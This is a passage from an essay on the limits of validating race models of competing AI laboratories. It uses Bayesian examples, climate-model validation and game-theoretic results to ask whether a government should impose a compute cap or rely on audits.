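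One can also dispute the premise that there are no instances by looking for events that resemble an AI catastrophe in some way. Freitas Groff (2023) did this to estimate the probability of extinction caused by artificial general intelligence by 2070. His estimates ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, depending on which events he used and how he combined them. A cap could justify 9 points of risk if the probability is 1 in 6, but not if it is 1 in 10,000. Loosely similar events are easy to find, but the estimates they give vary too widely to settle this government's decision.

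The remaining premise is that an unvalidated model should not inform decisions. The government has to choose anyway, and if it relies on audits, it also assumes something about how laboratories will behave. A reader of the essay by Narayanan and Kapoor raised a related objection, asking how they can be confident that restricting AI development is unnecessary if nobody can estimate the risk.

They answer that people who want restrictions bear more of the burden of proof and must justify their numbers, because a state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Someone who thinks that laboratories are imposing a risk on people who never agreed to it could put the burden on the laboratories instead.

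*A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a reply by an employee of the forecasting site Metaculus, adds that explicit probabilities let others track who has been right about AI progress. But such tracking doesn't show how much accurate forecasts of the next few years should raise confidence in a race model's account of how the race ends.

### What a passed test changes

In Bayesian reasoning, a passed test makes a model more probable only relative to models that gave the observed result a lower probability. Suppose the government considers three models equally likely. In model A, laboratories respond to each other's releases and will probably sprint once the prize is close. In model B, they mostly ignore one another. In model C, they respond to releases as in A but are unlikely to sprint, because each fears the shared danger.

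| Model | Probability before the tests | Probability the model gave to the observed patterns | Probability after the tests | Chance of a sprint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 33% | 0.3 | 43% | 80% |
| B | 33% | 0.1 | 14% | 20% |
| C | 33% | 0.3 | 43% | 20% |

Because the models start equal, the new probability of A is 0.3/(0.3 + 0.1 + 0.3), or 3/7. Before the tests, the forecast of a sprint is the average of 80, 20 and 20 percent, which is 40 percent. Afterwards it is

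(3/7 × 80) + (1/7 × 20) + (3/7 × 20) ≈ 46 percent

Model A passed the tests, but its alarming forecast gains little support because C passed them equally well. More tests of this kind would not help much. Even if they ruled out B, A and C would still be equally likely, and the probability of A's forecast would not rise above 50 percent.

The tests also can't settle a disagreement between people who start with different views of A and C. Suppose one adviser gives the three models probabilities of 60, 20 and 20 percent, and another gives them 20, 20 and 60 percent. The same tests raise the first adviser's forecast of a sprint from 56 to 62 percent and the second's from 32 to 34 percent. The gap between them grows from 24 to 28 percentage points, although both have reasoned correctly from the same evidence.

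The government should choose the cap with or without the tests, because 40 and 46 percent are both above the switching value of 30 percent. If the delay were as bad as 13 points of risk, the switching value would be 43 percent, and the same small change in the forecast would reverse the decision.

A single test on which A and C disagree could change the forecast much more. Suppose several laboratories are competing for a large contract with a fixed deadline. Model A gives a 90 percent chance that they will cut safety testing as the deadline approaches, while B and C each give 20 percent. The forecast probability of a final sprint would rise from 46 to 66 percent if the laboratories cut testing and fall to 25 percent if they didn't, in which case the government should rely on audits.

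However, the 90 and 20 percent figures depend on the assumption that a race for a contract is a good guide to the race for the most powerful AI. A supporter of model A could say that no contract is valuable enough to cause a sprint. The modeller would need to settle that question before the deadline.

### Why climate models can say more

Climate scientists also forecast a world nobody has observed, with twice as much carbon dioxide in the air as before industrialisation. But they have been publishing projections long enough to check some of them. *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (Hausfather, Drake and colleagues, 2020) compared 17 projections published between 1970 and 2001 with the temperatures that followed. Ten were consistent with the observed warming.

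A projection can fail because its physics is wrong or because people emitted more or less than the modeller assumed. To separate these errors, Hausfather and colleagues also compared projected and observed warming per unit of forcing, the change in the Earth's energy balance caused by greenhouse gases and other influences. By this measure, 14 of the 17 projections were consistent with observations. The middle scenario of a 1988 projection overestimated warming by about 54 percent, largely because it assumed too much growth in some gases.

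In the same comparison, a projection from 1970 had the second-best temperature score of the 17, but it was one of only three that failed the test of warming per unit of forcing. Its temperature score was lucky, because the model was too sensitive to greenhouse gases but left out all of them except carbon dioxide, and the two errors largely cancelled.

A race modeller could use the same method by publishing a forecast with its assumptions about compute, then later testing how well the model predicted the effect of compute on progress, separately from those assumptions. But the method would help less with competition. Hausfather and colleagues say that nobody can expect climate modellers to predict emissions accurately, because emissions depend on human behaviour, technological change and economic growth. In a race model, behaviour and technological change are the main things to predict, so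 setting them aside would leave little to test.

Climate scientists have also looked for ways to narrow forecasts using present-day measurements. They run many models and look for something measurable now that is closely related, across the models, to the future quantity they want to predict. Hall, Cox and colleagues (2019), in *Progressing Emergent Constraints on Future Climate Change*, call such a relationship an emergent constraint. Their main example is snow. When it melts, the darker ground absorbs more sunlight, which causes further warming. The strength of this effect under future climate change differed by a factor of about three between models, but models with a strong effect each spring also had a strong one in the future. Scientists can measure the spring effect in the real world, so they can tell which models are likely to get the future effect wrong.

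If race models had such a relationship, models that agreed about present behaviour would also agree about the final sprint. Models A and C lack one, so they can agree about the present yet give chances of 80 and 20 percent for a sprint.

Emergent constraints are not always reliable, even in climate science. With many possible measurements and few models, some strong correlations will arise by chance. Hall and colleagues therefore want evidence of the mechanism behind a relationship and a test on models that its discoverers did not use. *Emergent constraints on equilibrium climate sensitivity in CMIP5* (Schlund, Lauer and colleagues, 2020) tested 11 published constraints on how much the world would warm if carbon dioxide doubled. On a newer generation of models, nearly all were weaker, and the resulting ranges were on average 51 percent wider. The paper also cites a review that found only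 4 of 19 such constraints credible.

An emergent constraint cannot reveal a mistake that all the models share. This would be a serious problem for race modellers, who have few models and often reuse the same assumptions. For example, *Racing to Ruin* (2026) assumes that a firm's profits rise with its own technology and fall with its rival's, as do Fudenberg and Koh.

### What could do the work of physical law

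Energy is conserved now and will still be conserved in a much warmer world. This limits which combinations of past and future behaviour a climate model can have, although it does not make every forecast accurate. *Confronting climate models with observations*, a summary of a 2025 review by Simpson, Shaw and colleagues, reports that models have captured rising temperatures and heavier downpours but often get long-term patterns wrong in the tropical Pacific and the Southern Ocean. A race modeller would need a similar constraint to rule out A or C without waiting for a race to end.

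One possibility is that a result follows from accounting. In Gan's model, the shares of compute for customers, capability research and safety research must add up to 100 percent. His formula for arrival dates applies however much AI speeds up research as it improves. He assumes that takeoff lasts 18 months when a laboratory puts 50 percent of its compute into capability research. The formula then gives 14.4 months for a laboratory that puts in all its compute from the start, so a sprint could save less than four months. Gan also assumes that doubling research compute makes research about 41 percent faster at a given level of capability. If doubling compute doubled research speed, the minimum would still be 13 months.

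This limit applies to every motive for sprinting, so it holds whether A or C describes the laboratories correctly. Limits on chips and electricity could work the same way, since a laboratory that suddenly decides to sprint has to rely mostly on the equipment it already has. But a better algorithm could get more progress out of the same chips. We also can't infer how dangerous a sprint would be from a limit on how much time it saves. In Gan's calibration, three quarters of the hazard in an 18-month takeoff comes in the last three months.

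Another possibility is to prove a result that holds for any payoffs of a given kind. Gan shows that competing laboratories choose a faster pace than would be best for them jointly, whatever the size of the prize, as long as the value of a month's delay rises with the share of compute they put into capability research. Fudenberg and Koh show that restraint would be easier to sustain if firms cared at all about losses to the rest of society. In *Racing to Ruin*, when the risk of disaster is high relative to profits, each firm wants to stop if and only if its rival stops. If the firms cannot monitor each other well, this becomes a war of attrition, in which each waits for the other to give in.

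Such results can guide policy without exact numbers. The monitoring result, for instance, is a reason to combine any cap with inspections. But a theorem's conclusion is guaranteed only if its assumptions hold, and nobody has tested the assumptions about laboratories nearly as thoroughly as physicists have tested the conservation of energy. Those assumptions could also stop holding after a regime change, such as a government takeover.

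### Three uses and the evidence each needs

The government could use a race model to inform a decision in at least three ways, but the sceptic treats these as a single use.

| Use | Question for the government | Evidence needed | Is it available? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejecting a model | Should it stop relying on model B? | Reliable observations that B made improbable | Often, for behaviour that outsiders can see |
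| Ranking policies | Is a cap better than audits alone? | The same ranking in all the models that survive testing, and evidence against conditions that would reverse it | Partly |
| Giving probabilities or dates | How likely is a sprint, and when would it come? | Many comparable outcomes, or a reliable theory with well-tested parts | Only for milestones before the end |

Rejecting a model takes the least evidence. If A and C gave three independent results a probability of 0.3 each and B gave them 0.1 each, the probability of B would fall from 33 percent to about 2 percent. The government could then dismiss advice that depends on laboratories ignoring one another, but the results would not help it decide whether A or C was right.

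Ranking policies is harder, because the models must get the effects of each policy right as well as the laboratories' present behaviour. But some rankings have a wide margin for error. Gan calculates that if every laboratory had to spend 25 percent of its compute on safety, up from 5 percent in his baseline, the probability of catastrophe in a race would fall from 75 to about 54 percent. With a common rule on capability research, it would be about 4 percent. Even if these figures were far off, the common rule could still be much safer.

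But the ranking can reverse if we assume that the danger comes from using AI rather than from training it. In Gan's example, an AI creates the same danger in every month of use, and training a stronger one adds none. If safety knowledge builds up at a constant rate, slower development only means more months of exposure, so a cap would increase the risk. To rank the policies, the government therefore needs evidence on whether use or training is the main source of danger, which better measurements of rivalry would not provide.

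Narayanan and Kapoor suggest choosing policies that suit a range of risk estimates and help on balance even if the risk is negligible. The cap fails this test because it causes delay, while audits might pass if they also make products more reliable. But the same reader asked whether policies should also help if the risk is high. Audits may fail that test, since in Gan's model they leave laboratories with as much to gain from speeding up as before. The government therefore still has to judge whether the chance of a sprint is above or below 30 percent, though it doesn't need a more exact estimate.

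An exact probability needs the most support, and a good forecasting record cannot provide that support for very rare events. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who knows the true probability of every event and another who also knows it but never forecasts below 1 percent, and so greatly exaggerates the smallest risks. The first forecaster would need about a hundred million forecasts to be 95 percent sure of scoring better under the logarithmic score, or a trillion under the Brier score.

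Predicted dates for intermediate milestones are easier to test, and Narayanan and Kapoor accept that forecasting such milestones well is evidence of future skill. A model that has correctly dated several milestones might help the government decide when to have inspectors ready. Its date for the final sprint would still depend on how laboratories behave near the end, so the government would do better to tie the cap to something inspectors can observe, such as a sharp rise in the share of compute devoted to capability research.
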